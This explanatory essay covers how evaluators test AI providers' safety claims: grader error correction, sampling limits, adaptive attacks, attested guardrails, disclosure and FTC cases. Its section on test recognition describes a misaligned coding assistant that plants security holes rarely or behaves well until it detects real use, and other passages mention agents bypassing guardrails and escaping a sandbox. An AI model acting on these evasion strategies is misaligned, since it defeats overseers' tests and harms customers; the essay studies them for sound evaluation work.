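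Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a grader with 90% sensitivity and 97% specificity flags 5% of runs. The estimated true failure rate is (0.05 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.02 / 0.87, or about 2.3%. In 1,000 runs, about 23 would be real failures, and the grader would flag about 21 of them. It would also flag about 29 of the 977 clean runs, so more than half of its flags would be false alarms. An evaluator who reported the uncorrected 5% would wrongly contradict a claim that fewer than 3% of runs fail.

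The corrected figure is also uncertain, because the evaluator has to estimate the grader's error rates from runs that people have labelled. Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that accounts for this uncertainty. If people had labelled 100 failures and 100 clean runs, the 95% interval in this example would extend from 0% to about 5.8%. With 1,000 labelled clean runs instead of 100, it would narrow to between 0.4% and 4.4%. Labelling more clean runs helps most here because most runs are clean, so a small error in the estimated specificity has a large effect on the corrected figure.

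When the grader flags few runs, a person can read them all. This removes the false alarms, so the only errors left are the failures that the grader missed. With 90% sensitivity, supporting a rate below 1% takes 332 runs without a confirmed failure instead of 299. For an absolute claim, a person should always check a flagged run, because the verdict may depend on it alone.

Asking the same grader to rate a reply again adds little information, because a grader that misreads a reply once will usually misread it again. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports that, on one benchmark, ten ratings of the same item provided as much information as between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings.

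The correction fails when the grader is poor. It divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is zero for a grader no better than chance, as Fiedler (2026) points out in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. The closer this divisor is to zero, the more the correction magnifies any error in the labelled sample.

Fiedler also tested whether an evaluator can measure a grader's error rates on one model and reuse them for another. Lee and colleagues had shown that this works if the grader's errors depend only on whether an answer is right. On biology questions, that assumption was badly wrong. For one grader, Mistral Large, the denominator was 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B. In one subject, reusing the error rates produced a confident but wrong estimate of which model was better. An evaluator who compares two versions of a service,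 or compares runs with and without a protection, should therefore label a sample of answers from each.

### What a sample leaves out

These bounds apply only to the kind of attempts the evaluator sampled. Kaur explains why by imagining a service that fails only on a kind of request that is almost absent from the test but common in real use. A test of any feasible size will probably find no failures, yet the service will fail often for its customers. A test without failures therefore places no limit on the failure rate in real use unless the evaluator has reason to think the test resembles that use.

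Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real chatbot queries and found that the prompts resembled each other about three times as closely as they resembled the queries. Most of the real queries were ordinary, so this doesn't show that the sets are bad tests of an attack.

Attackers make the problem worse because they choose which requests to send. If a filter fails on one request in 10,000, a random sample of 299 will probably miss it, but an attacker who finds that request can use it every time. Even an accurate average failure rate may be irrelevant to a claim about attackers, so such a claim needs adaptive testing.

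In an adaptive test, the tester bases each message on the reply to the last. Kaur counts 100 such messages as one trial because they are not independent. A second trial has to start afresh, with a different tester or random seed. The ten messages that Promptfoo sent to Letta Code were one trial, so we can infer very little about the failure rate from their failure.

A few good trials can still be informative. Suppose a campaign of attacks succeeds against 90% of unsafe services and 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign then multiplies the odds that the service is safe by nine. If the campaign instead succeeded against 85% of safe services, its failure would multiply those odds by only 1.5. The evaluator can estimate the success rate against unsafe services from the protection-off run. The rate against safe services is harder to measure, because the evaluator would need a service already known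 to be safe.

### When a model can recognise a test

Sampling also assumes that the model behaves the same way in a test as in ordinary use. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) analyses what happens when the model may behave differently.

In their example, a company runs 1,000 tests on a coding assistant and releases it only if no test reveals a security hole in its code. Customers then use it 10,000 times. The company begins with a 50% probability that the assistant is misaligned, here meaning that it behaves as if it wanted to plant security holes after release. The value of 1,000 clean tests depends on what such an assistant could detect:

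| Assumption about a misaligned assistant | What 1,000 clean tests show |
|---|---|
| It plants a hole 1% of the time, in tests and in use | The probability that it is misaligned falls below 1 in 20,000 |
| It can always tell a test from real use | Nothing, so the probability stays at 50% |
| It can never tell them apart and chooses the best rate for its goal | The probability falls to about 27% |

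In the third case, the assistant does best by planting a hole about once per 1,000 uses. The tests would catch it 63% of the time, and if it passed, it would plant about ten holes in customers' code.

A misaligned assistant that can only sometimes tell real use from tests can be as hard to catch as one that always can. If real use often contains unmistakable signs that it is real, the assistant's best strategy may be to behave well until it sees one. It would then pass every test, so adding more tests would not help. If only tests contain unmistakable signs of what they are, the assistant has no reason to wait when it sees no sign, and tests without signs can catch it. Evaluators should therefore make tests look like real use and also look for features of real use that no test has.

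This models a strategic system, and evidence about current systems is mixed. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned being under evaluation in about 9% of transcripts from one alignment test. Such remarks were extremely rare in the test environments of *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), although a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

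Models that recognise a test also don't always change their behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites Abdelnabi and Salem, who found that altering models' awareness of being tested changed their behaviour, but the size and direction of the change varied between models. It also cites Knecht and colleagues, who added or removed statements of awareness in the reasoning of open models and found at most small effects on the answers. An evaluator can't correct a failure rate for an effect this variable. The practical remedy is to separate claims that depend on the model's behaviour from those that don't.

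### Claims that behavioural tests cannot verify

In their May 2026 position paper, *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu argue that regulators now ask for assurances that behavioural tests can't give. They focus on three: that a model has no hidden objectives, that it shows no early signs of escaping human control, and that its ability to cause a catastrophe is limited.

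Behavioural tests record only what a model does. A model that conceals an objective throughout a test can therefore leave the same record as a model with no such objective, as the two histories do in Zhao's proof about an agent's own log.

Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim "fragile" if no independent party can reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or if the evidence is the wrong kind to support it. A fragile claim may still be true.

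One paper examines 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks, and color-codes each by whether outside verifiers have the access they would need. Green means verifiers can routinely check what the document asks for. Amber means they could partly check it with specially arranged access, and red means they would need access that is not in use at scale.

| Code | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 3 | The EU AI Act's rules on human oversight and conformity assessment; California's SB-53; California's SB-1047, which never became law |
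| Amber | 16 | The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk; South Korea's AI Basic Act |
| Green and amber | 1 | Singapore's AI Verify |
| Not coded | 1 | A United Nations General Assembly resolution |

(Their text mentions four red entries, apparently because it counts SB-1047 twice.)

The coding is weaker evidence than the argument. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 entries against the original legal texts, and they acknowledge that the codes involve judgement. They code SB-53 red and the EU's rules on systemic risk amber, even though they list behavioural tests and documents as the accepted evidence for both. They say SB-53 explicitly requires a report on how the developer assessed catastrophic risk, but they only infer that such a report would need to establish the absence of hidden objectives. They concede that many regulators may have deliberately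 asked for a documented process instead of proof of a result. So the claim that laws "demand" the impossible is probably too strong for most of the list.

The central argument is sound if the model conceals the property perfectly. If the model sometimes fails to conceal it, or can't tell a test from real use, a clean result is some evidence, as in the third case of Kovařík and colleagues. It is still not verification, since a 27% chance of misalignment is too high to be reassuring. The argument also applies only to clean results, because a test that shows a model deceiving its user contradicts the claim that it never deceives.

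Seth and Sankarapu themselves accept behavioural tests for narrower claims, such as limits on bias or the presence of a capability. Most claims about sandboxes, permissions and filters are of this narrower kind:

| Claim | Does the argument apply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The model has no hidden objectives | Yes | Concealment leaves the same record as absence |
| The model refuses harmful requests in real use | Partly | The model may refuse more often when it recognises a test |
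| Code in the sandbox cannot reach outside machines | No | The evaluator can run the code without the model |
| The agent cannot send an email without approval | No, if the harness enforces the rule | The evaluator can submit the tool call directly |
| The filter blocks 99% of a fixed set of requests | No, if the filter is a separate component | The evaluator can send the set to the filter and count |

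A test that finds no failures can't prove the third and fourth claims either, but only because the evaluator may have missed a route. An engineer can look for missed routes by reading the code or configuration, whereas nobody can yet read a model's objectives from its weights with similar confidence.

Some researchers raise a similar objection, arguing that developers should limit what a model can do whether or not it is misaligned, so that nobody has to prove what its objectives are. Seth and Sankarapu reply that such controls address a different question from the one that matters under some laws. That is a fair point about law, but a customer who wants to know whether an agent can email a stranger needs to know about the controls.

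For the remaining claims, they propose evidence from inside the model. One method uses a linear probe, a simple classifier that detects signs of a property in the model's internal activity. They cite an experiment by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues in which probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Another method alters parts of the model's internal activity to see whether its behaviour changes, and a third compares the model before and after safety training. They want an independent verifier to repeat all three inside protected hardware, so that the developer's model stays secret.

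This evidence could also be fragile, since a probe may react to something that merely accompanies the property. Seth and Sankarapu consider this the strongest objection to their proposal and answer that agreement between three methods is better evidence than any one of them alone. They also expect the hardware to handle probes on models of up to about 70 billion parameters, but not yet the full procedure on the largest models. Nobody has run the proposed trial. Seth and Sankarapu would revise their position if, within two or three years, behavioural tests routinely caught hidden objectives before release, or if the internal methods proved no better at catching them.

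### Proving that a filter ran

Protected hardware can already help with a more modest claim. Someone who uses an agent on another company's server can't see whether the advertised filter is running. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, describe a way for the company to prove it while keeping the rest of its agent private. A guardrail, in their usage, is a content filter or similar check on what an agent does. The procedure has six steps:

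1. The company puts an open-source guardrail inside a wrapper program, also open-source, that handles everything entering and leaving the agent.
2. A processor with a protected area loads the wrapper and computes a hash of its code, called a measurement.
3. The company loads its private agent into the protected area. The measurement does not cover the agent.
4. A user sends a message, and the wrapper runs the agent and applies the guardrail.
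5. The hardware signs a document that contains the measurement and a hash of the message and the response.
6. The user computes the expected measurement from the public code and compares it with the one in the document. The user also checks the signature and the second hash.

If the company removes or edits the guardrail, the measurement changes. If it swaps the response afterwards, the second hash no longer matches. Jin and colleagues built the system for OpenClaw agents on Amazon's cloud and simulated three kinds of cheating. The checks detected all 10 attempts with altered guardrail code, all 100 with an altered document and all 100 with an altered response.

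The protected hardware made every part of the process slower:

| Step | Ordinary server | Protected hardware | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content filter (Llama Guard 3) | 421 ms | 547 ms | 29.7% |
| Response, first dataset | 2,050 ms | 2,828 ms | 38.0% |
| Fact checker (Loki) | 15,964 ms | 20,408 ms | 27.8% |
| Response, second dataset | 1,930 ms | 2,408 ms | 24.8% |

Jin and colleagues report an average overhead of 34%, although the simple average of these four figures is about 30%. Producing the signed document took another 98 milliseconds, and checking it took 5. The server cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times as much as a small ordinary server that could run the same agent, mainly because the protected area needs much more memory.

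A valid document supports the claim that this guardrail code ran for this response. The hardware keeps an independent record, provided the user trusts Amazon, which runs it. The document doesn't show that the guardrail decided correctly. In the same experiments, Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of unsafe content, and the hardware would have signed equally valid documents for the 46% that the guardrail missed. Jin and colleagues warn companies not to advertise the system as proof of safety.

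A dishonest company could also study the public guardrail and build an agent whose harmful answers get past it. If the private agent can run commands inside the protected area, it might bypass the guardrail altogether, so Jin and colleagues suggest limiting the private part to prompts that cannot execute anything.

An evaluator would mainly use such a proof to connect a test result to a running service. If a filter missed 2% of harmful requests in a test, a matching measurement shows that the service runs the same filter code. In the experiments, though, the wrapper sent text to Llama Guard 3 through an outside company's interface. The measurement covered the code that sent the text but not the model itself, so the model could have changed while the measurement stayed the same.

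## Reporting a gap and following it to a fix

A verdict is useful only if other people can act on it. The provider's engineers need enough detail to reproduce the failure, and customers need to know whether it affects the version they run. Both also need to know what the evaluator did not test, or they may conclude more than the result supports.

### From "the sandbox is broken" to a finding

Fernhill, an invented company, sells a coding agent and states in its manual that commands the agent runs cannot change files outside the project folder when the sandbox is on. An evaluator finds that a canary file has changed and tells Fernhill that "the sandbox is broken". An engineer reading this can't tell which boundary failed, on which version, or whether the sandbox was on. A customer might conclude that the agent can also read private files and send them out, which nobody tested.

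A usable report would look like this:

| Entry | Contents |
|---|---|
| Claim | "With the sandbox on, commands the agent runs cannot change files outside the project folder" |
| Source and date | Fernhill's manual, copy saved on 14 April 2026 |
| Version and configuration | Version 2.6.1 on Linux, fresh installation, sandbox on, other settings at their defaults |
| Threat model | A careless agent doing ordinary work, with no attacker |
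| Test | 150 different programming tasks, one run each from a clean snapshot, with a canary in a neighbouring folder |
| Oracle | A script compared the canary with a saved copy, and a kernel log showed which process had changed it |
| Result | Commands changed the canary in 9 of 150 runs (6%, with a 95% interval of about 3% to 11%) |
| Protection-off run | Commands changed the canary in 64 of 150 runs |
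| Verdict | Contradicted |
| Likely harm | The agent could damage a customer's other projects |
| Not tested | Reading files, network access, hostile instructions, other operating systems |
| Provider's reply | 8 May: Fernhill reproduced the failure. 9 June: it released a fix in version 2.7.0 |
| Retest | 11 June, version 2.7.0: commands made no changes in 150 new tasks |
| Valid until | Fernhill changes the sandbox, the default settings or the wording of the claim |

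Commands changed a file outside the project folder in 9 of 150 runs of version 2.6.1 on Linux with the sandbox on, although Fernhill had stated that this could not happen.

The canary had actually changed in 11 runs. In two of them, the agent's built-in editing tool made the change, and Fernhill had written that the sandbox does not cover that tool. If the evaluator had counted those two as sandbox failures, Fernhill could have used them to cast doubt on the other nine. The evaluator reports the two separately, as a weakness that customers should know about.

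The interval helps customers estimate how often the failure would occur on similar tasks, but it doesn't affect the verdict on this absolute claim. The likely harm is harder to judge because it depends on what customers keep next to their projects. Harm has its own entry so that a disagreement about severity doesn't reopen the question of whether the claim was true.

Engineers who write safety cases face a similar record-keeping problem. They use the term "defeater" for anything that weakens a safety claim, such as a wrong assumption or unreliable evidence. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) draws on 46 papers to derive 16 criteria for documenting a defeater. Many of the criteria match entries in the table, such as the version, the affected component and the severity. Others are easy to forget, including the risk that remains after a repair, the events that should prompt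 another check, and the arguments each side made. The paper recommends keeping even the rejected arguments, because reviewers can learn from them and the final document usually leaves them out. For an evaluator, this means keeping the whole correspondence with the provider. Gohar and colleagues have tried the cards on two case studies but have not yet run user studies, so it is unclear how much the cards improve a review.

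### Telling the provider before the public

Security researchers usually report a weakness privately and give the provider time to repair it, because publishing the details would help attackers. The evaluator sends the provider's security contact a full report, including the inputs and logs needed to reproduce the failure, and proposes a publication date, commonly ninety days later. The deadline gives the provider a reason to act and lets the evaluator warn customers if the provider does nothing.

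Suppose the evaluator reported the Fernhill failure on 24 April and proposed to publish on 23 July. Fernhill released its fix in June, so the evaluator could publish an advisory as soon as the retest was complete. An advisory lists the affected versions, the claim, the protection that failed, the version with the fix, and anything customers can do before they update. The evaluator might keep the nine failing tasks private for another month while customers update. Li likewise withheld details of unrepaired faults in command checkers.

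Some cases call for a different timetable. If attackers are already using the weakness, or if customers can protect themselves by changing a setting, an early warning without technical details may do more good than silence. If the provider says it will not fix the problem, waiting longer mainly leaves customers uninformed. By the time BeyondTrust published its AgentCore findings, 196 days after reporting them, AWS had chosen to change its documentation instead of the product. If a test reaches a real person's data, the evaluator should stop and tell the provider immediately, whatever the agreed date.

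A failure in a widely used model may affect hundreds of products whose makers the evaluator cannot identify. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) argues that AI lacks the disclosure system that software security has developed. It proposes standard flaw reports and rules of conduct for the researchers who file them. It also calls on providers to run disclosure programmes that accept a broad range of flaws and protect good-faith researchers from legal action. Shared infrastructure would then pass a report on to everyone the flaw affects.

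### Gaps that are not vulnerabilities

Systems for reporting software vulnerabilities are designed for exploitable, patchable defects in a particular version of a product, but many gaps don't fit that description.

Suppose a provider claims that its filter blocks 99% of harmful requests, and a sound test finds that it blocks 95%. No single line of code is at fault, and retraining the filter may correct some errors while introducing others. The provider's security team knows that every filter misses something, so it may close the report as a known limitation. But the evaluator is reporting that the 99% figure is wrong, and customers may have used that figure to decide whether they needed a second filter.

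A gap may also come from a document, as when Cursor's pages contradicted each other about approving terminal commands. The program may have worked as its designers intended, so the right fix could be to edit a sentence, which is unlikely to count as a security patch. The Copilot fault was also hard to classify as a security problem because, according to Microsoft, nobody saw an email they were not entitled to open.

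Providers' own rules further limit which reports they act on. OpenClaw, for example, lists the kinds of report that its developers usually close. Such a list is a reasonable way to ration engineers' time, but it determines only whether the developers will act on a report. A rejection is therefore not evidence that the provider's claim is true, nor is a reward evidence that it was false, because a provider may pay for reports of a weakness it never promised to prevent. Evaluators should read the rules before submitting a report, since a programme may also set conditions on publication.

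To keep a report from being misfiled, the evaluator can quote the claim at the top and ask whether the provider intends to change the service's behaviour or the claim's wording. If the security team says the matter is outside its scope, the evaluator can send the same report to whoever maintains the documentation or the filter.

### What the provider may answer

A provider may dispute the test. If it accepts the facts, it can fix the product, narrow the claim, change a default or say the behaviour is intended. These responses affect customers very differently.

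| Reply | Customers who relied on the old wording | What the evaluator checks next |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the product | They are protected once they update, but earlier damage remains | The failing cases, new cases of the same kind, and whether permitted work still succeeds |
| Narrow the claim | They are as exposed as before and may not know it | Whether the service meets the new wording |
| Change a default | New customers are protected, but existing installations may keep the old setting | A fresh installation and an upgraded one |
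| Call it intended | Nothing changes, so they need a protection of their own | Whether the provider had disclosed the behaviour before the test |
| Dispute the test | They don't yet know whether they were protected | A new run that corrects the alleged mistake |

A narrower claim may be honest. Anthropic narrowed its statement about where Claude Code can write so that it covers only Manual mode, and the new wording gives customers who read it a more accurate picture. But customers rarely reread a manual, and the edit doesn't help those who built a process around the earlier promise. The evaluator should therefore keep the old verdict, with its date, and add a new one for the new wording. The provider can help by telling existing customers what it used to promise and what has changed.

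When a provider responds to a report by calling the behaviour intended, it matters whether the provider had disclosed that behaviour beforehand. OpenClaw's developers had already documented that the agent runs commands on the host without approval, so a customer could have known. An explanation published only after the report does not change the verdict on the provider's earlier wording.

A provider that disputes the test may be right. The evaluator may have used an old version, left the protection off, or counted an action that the claim excludes, like the two edits in the Fernhill test. The evaluator should ask the provider to identify the specific error, then correct it and run the test again, preferably with the provider's engineers watching. If the failure disappears, the evaluator should withdraw the finding as publicly as they announced it. If the two sides still disagree, a third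 party can repeat the test from the saved snapshot.

To confirm the fix, the evaluator ran 150 new tasks of the same kind, since Fernhill had seen the nine failing ones and its repair might have worked only for them. If commands were still changing the canary at a rate of 6%, the chance of 150 clean runs would have been 0.94^150, or about 0.01%, so the result is strong evidence that the update made a difference. But it shows only that the rate is below about 2%, with 95% confidence. The evaluator can report that the known failure is gone and that the retest did not contradict Fernhill's absolute claim, but not that the claim is now supported.

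Like any test of a protection, the retest also needs its own protection-off run and some ordinary work inside the project folder.

### What readers of a published evaluation need

The Fernhill report is addressed mainly to Fernhill. Someone who reads it later, perhaps while choosing a product, also needs to know who ran the test, who paid for it and whether Fernhill could have stopped its publication.

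Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose a checklist for this kind of context, based on 25 earlier papers and interviews with 10 experts. They want auditors to justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations throughout. The checklist then covers six subjects:

1. who the auditors are, including their expertise and background;
2. what they evaluated, and what would make the result obsolete;
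3. how they evaluated it and how to interpret the scores;
4. what access, time, money and computing power they had;
5. how they were chosen and paid, and any conflicts of interest;
6. who reviewed the work, and how readers can submit corrections.

The researchers compared this list with 20 evaluation reports that developers and outside organisations published on advanced models between 2023 and early 2025.

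| Information | Reports that gave at least some of it, of 20 |
|---|---|
| Limitations | 18 |
| Assumptions | 12 |
| Auditors' expertise | 12 |
| Auditors' access and resources | 7 |
| Selection of auditors, conflicts of interest or contracts | 3 |
| Auditors' background | 3 |
| What would make the result obsolete | 0 |

Only three reports mentioned selection or contracts, and they mostly described the people hired for comparison with the model, not the auditors. Scores also varied within a single company, with four Google DeepMind documents averaging between 0.56 and 1.44 on a scale from 0 to 2.

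Staufer and colleagues scored what the reports disclosed, not the quality of the evaluations. A report that said it had no outside review, and explained why, could get full marks for that item. The reports are also old for this field, so current ones may be better. Still, the missing items matter when a provider pays for the test. If it commissions three evaluations and publishes only the most flattering, readers can't tell from the methods section. The checklist therefore asks about "opinion shopping" and about confidentiality agreements that could keep auditors from publishing critical findings.

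Missing expiry conditions are an especially serious problem in tests of claims, because providers often change their products and documents. The Fernhill report has a one-line "valid until" entry, from which a reader with version 2.8 can see that the result may no longer apply.

More thorough reporting takes more time, and Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that it could burden small organisations. They also found that policymakers tend to read evaluation reports only at a high level. An evaluator can address both concerns with a short summary that quotes the claim, gives the verdict and lists what was not tested, followed by the full table for those who need it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for disclosing evaluations of chemical and biological dangers.

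The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on more general guidance. In July it published a draft, AI 300-1, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), which offers templates for documenting datasets and models. The draft defines a model as only the architecture and parameters, so it does not cover harnesses, sandboxes, permission rules or the filters that check a model's output. Amironesei and Dunietz explain that documentation practices for whole systems are less mature, and they ask reviewers how the scope could be widened. Until it is widened, the draft will do little about the shortage of documented protections that the AI Agent Index found.

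Several of its fields would still be useful if providers applied them to their services:

| Field in the default model template | Status | Use when testing a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Version of the document | Required | Shows which wording the evaluator tested |
| Change log, with reasons for changes | Optional | Shows when a protection changed |
| Third-party evaluation, with the access given | Optional | Shows what outsiders could examine |
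| Reliability of results, such as confidence intervals | Optional | Shows how certain a reported rate is |
| Incident reports | Recommended if the model was already in use | Shows known failures |

The document version is the most helpful of these, because a model can stay the same while its provider rewrites the claims about it. But Amironesei and Dunietz recommend only that organisations consider whether and how to keep old versions available, so evaluators would still have to save their own copies.

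The draft is voluntary, and its requirements determine only whether a provider can truthfully say that it conforms. A provider that advertises conformity would be making a new claim, which an evaluator could check field by field.

NIST's other draft, AI 200-2, covers evaluation itself and explicitly includes systems built from agents. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) describes it as a four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organisation's own objectives. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (Marks, 2026) reports that the draft contains no standard list of tests for every system to pass. It also warns that a measure can stop being a good measure when it becomes a target.

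In Common Criteria terms, testing a provider's claims addresses correctness, while starting from the customer's objectives raises the question of sufficiency. Marks, a risk and compliance consultant, suggests that anyone relying on an evaluation should ask what it was meant to find out, why the evaluators chose those measurements, which assumptions affected the results and what they did not test. A customer could ask Fernhill's evaluator the same questions.

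The comment periods for the two drafts ended on 16 September and 6 October 2026. NIST plans to submit the final documentation guidance to the committees that write international standards. The committees may change it or decline to take it up.

### When a false claim has legal consequences

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies whose claims mislead consumers. Its cases against two companies selling AI products show what it expects of sellers' claims, although neither product was a language-model agent.

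Workado sold a tool to detect whether a person or an AI had written a text. According to the FTC, the company claimed to have developed the tool with a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. In its April 2025 complaint, the FTC alleged that the underlying model had been trained or fine-tuned to classify only academic writing effectively. *Government Puts AI Companies on Notice About Boastful Advertising*, an article by the law firm Fisher Phillips, puts the tool's accuracy on other text at about 53%, little better than guessing.

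The FTC approved a final order against Workado on 28 August 2025, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues*. Workado may call a detection product effective only if the claim is not misleading and the company has competent and reliable evidence for it at the time. It must keep that evidence, email eligible customers about the settlement, and submit compliance reports. Workado agreed to the order, so the case ended without a trial.

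This standard is stricter than the three verdicts in one respect. A claim that an evaluator calls undecidable may be true, but Workado would breach the order by making it without evidence. A favourable result from a later test would not cure the breach. The order binds only Workado, but other providers would be wise to keep dated evidence for the figures they publish.

In the other case, from November 2024, the FTC accused Evolv Technologies of falsely advertising that its AI-powered scanners would detect all weapons while ignoring harmless belongings. According to the FTC, a scanner reportedly failed to detect a seven-inch knife, which someone then used to stab a student. School officials raised the scanner's sensitivity after the attack, and it then reportedly had a "50% false alarm rate". Anyone retesting a scanner after such a change would have to measure both missed weapons and false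 alarms, just as a test of a content filter has to measure both kinds of error.

The proposed settlement would let certain schools cancel contracts signed between 1 April 2022 and 30 June 2023. This would help customers who had relied on the old wording, whereas correcting the advertisement would not. The settlement would also bar Evolv from misrepresenting any test or its results. It would take effect only when a judge approved and signed it. Evolv said it was pleased that the FTC "did not challenge the fundamental effectiveness of our technology", according to PYMNTS's *FTC: Evolv Oversold Abilities of AI-Powered Weapon Detector*. The company argued that the dispute was mainly about its marketing, but customers rely on marketing claims when deciding whether to buy.

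The FTC's approach can change with its leadership and with government policy. In December 2025 it reviewed its 2024 order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool had allegedly let subscribers produce fake customer reviews. According to Mondaq, a legal publisher, the FTC concluded that its complaint did not meet the legal requirements and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation. The case concerned what customers could do with the tool, so the decision does not show that the FTC has become more tolerant of unsupported claims.

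The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reports that the inquiry began in the summer. A senior official said it covered alleged unfair or deceptive acts, according to The Pulse of NH's *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). In October the FTC subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, citing an unnamed source, reports that the subpoenas cover documents about security incidents and safeguards, and some marketing materials. Investigators could use these to compare what the companies knew with what they told customers.

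Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, noted on 1 October that the FTC had not said whether it had found any violation. Engadget also reports that eight state attorneys general have sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, but their claims are still allegations. An evaluator who publishes a gap should be just as careful not to present it as a proven violation. A test result can justify calling a claim "contradicted", but "deceptive" is a legal conclusion that depends on more than the test.

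In Illinois, SB 315 requires independent audits from 2028. Customers who want to use such an audit will need to know whether it tested the protections in the product they bought or reviewed only the developer's procedures. They will also need the details that published evaluations have most often left out, especially who chose and paid the auditors and what access the auditors had.
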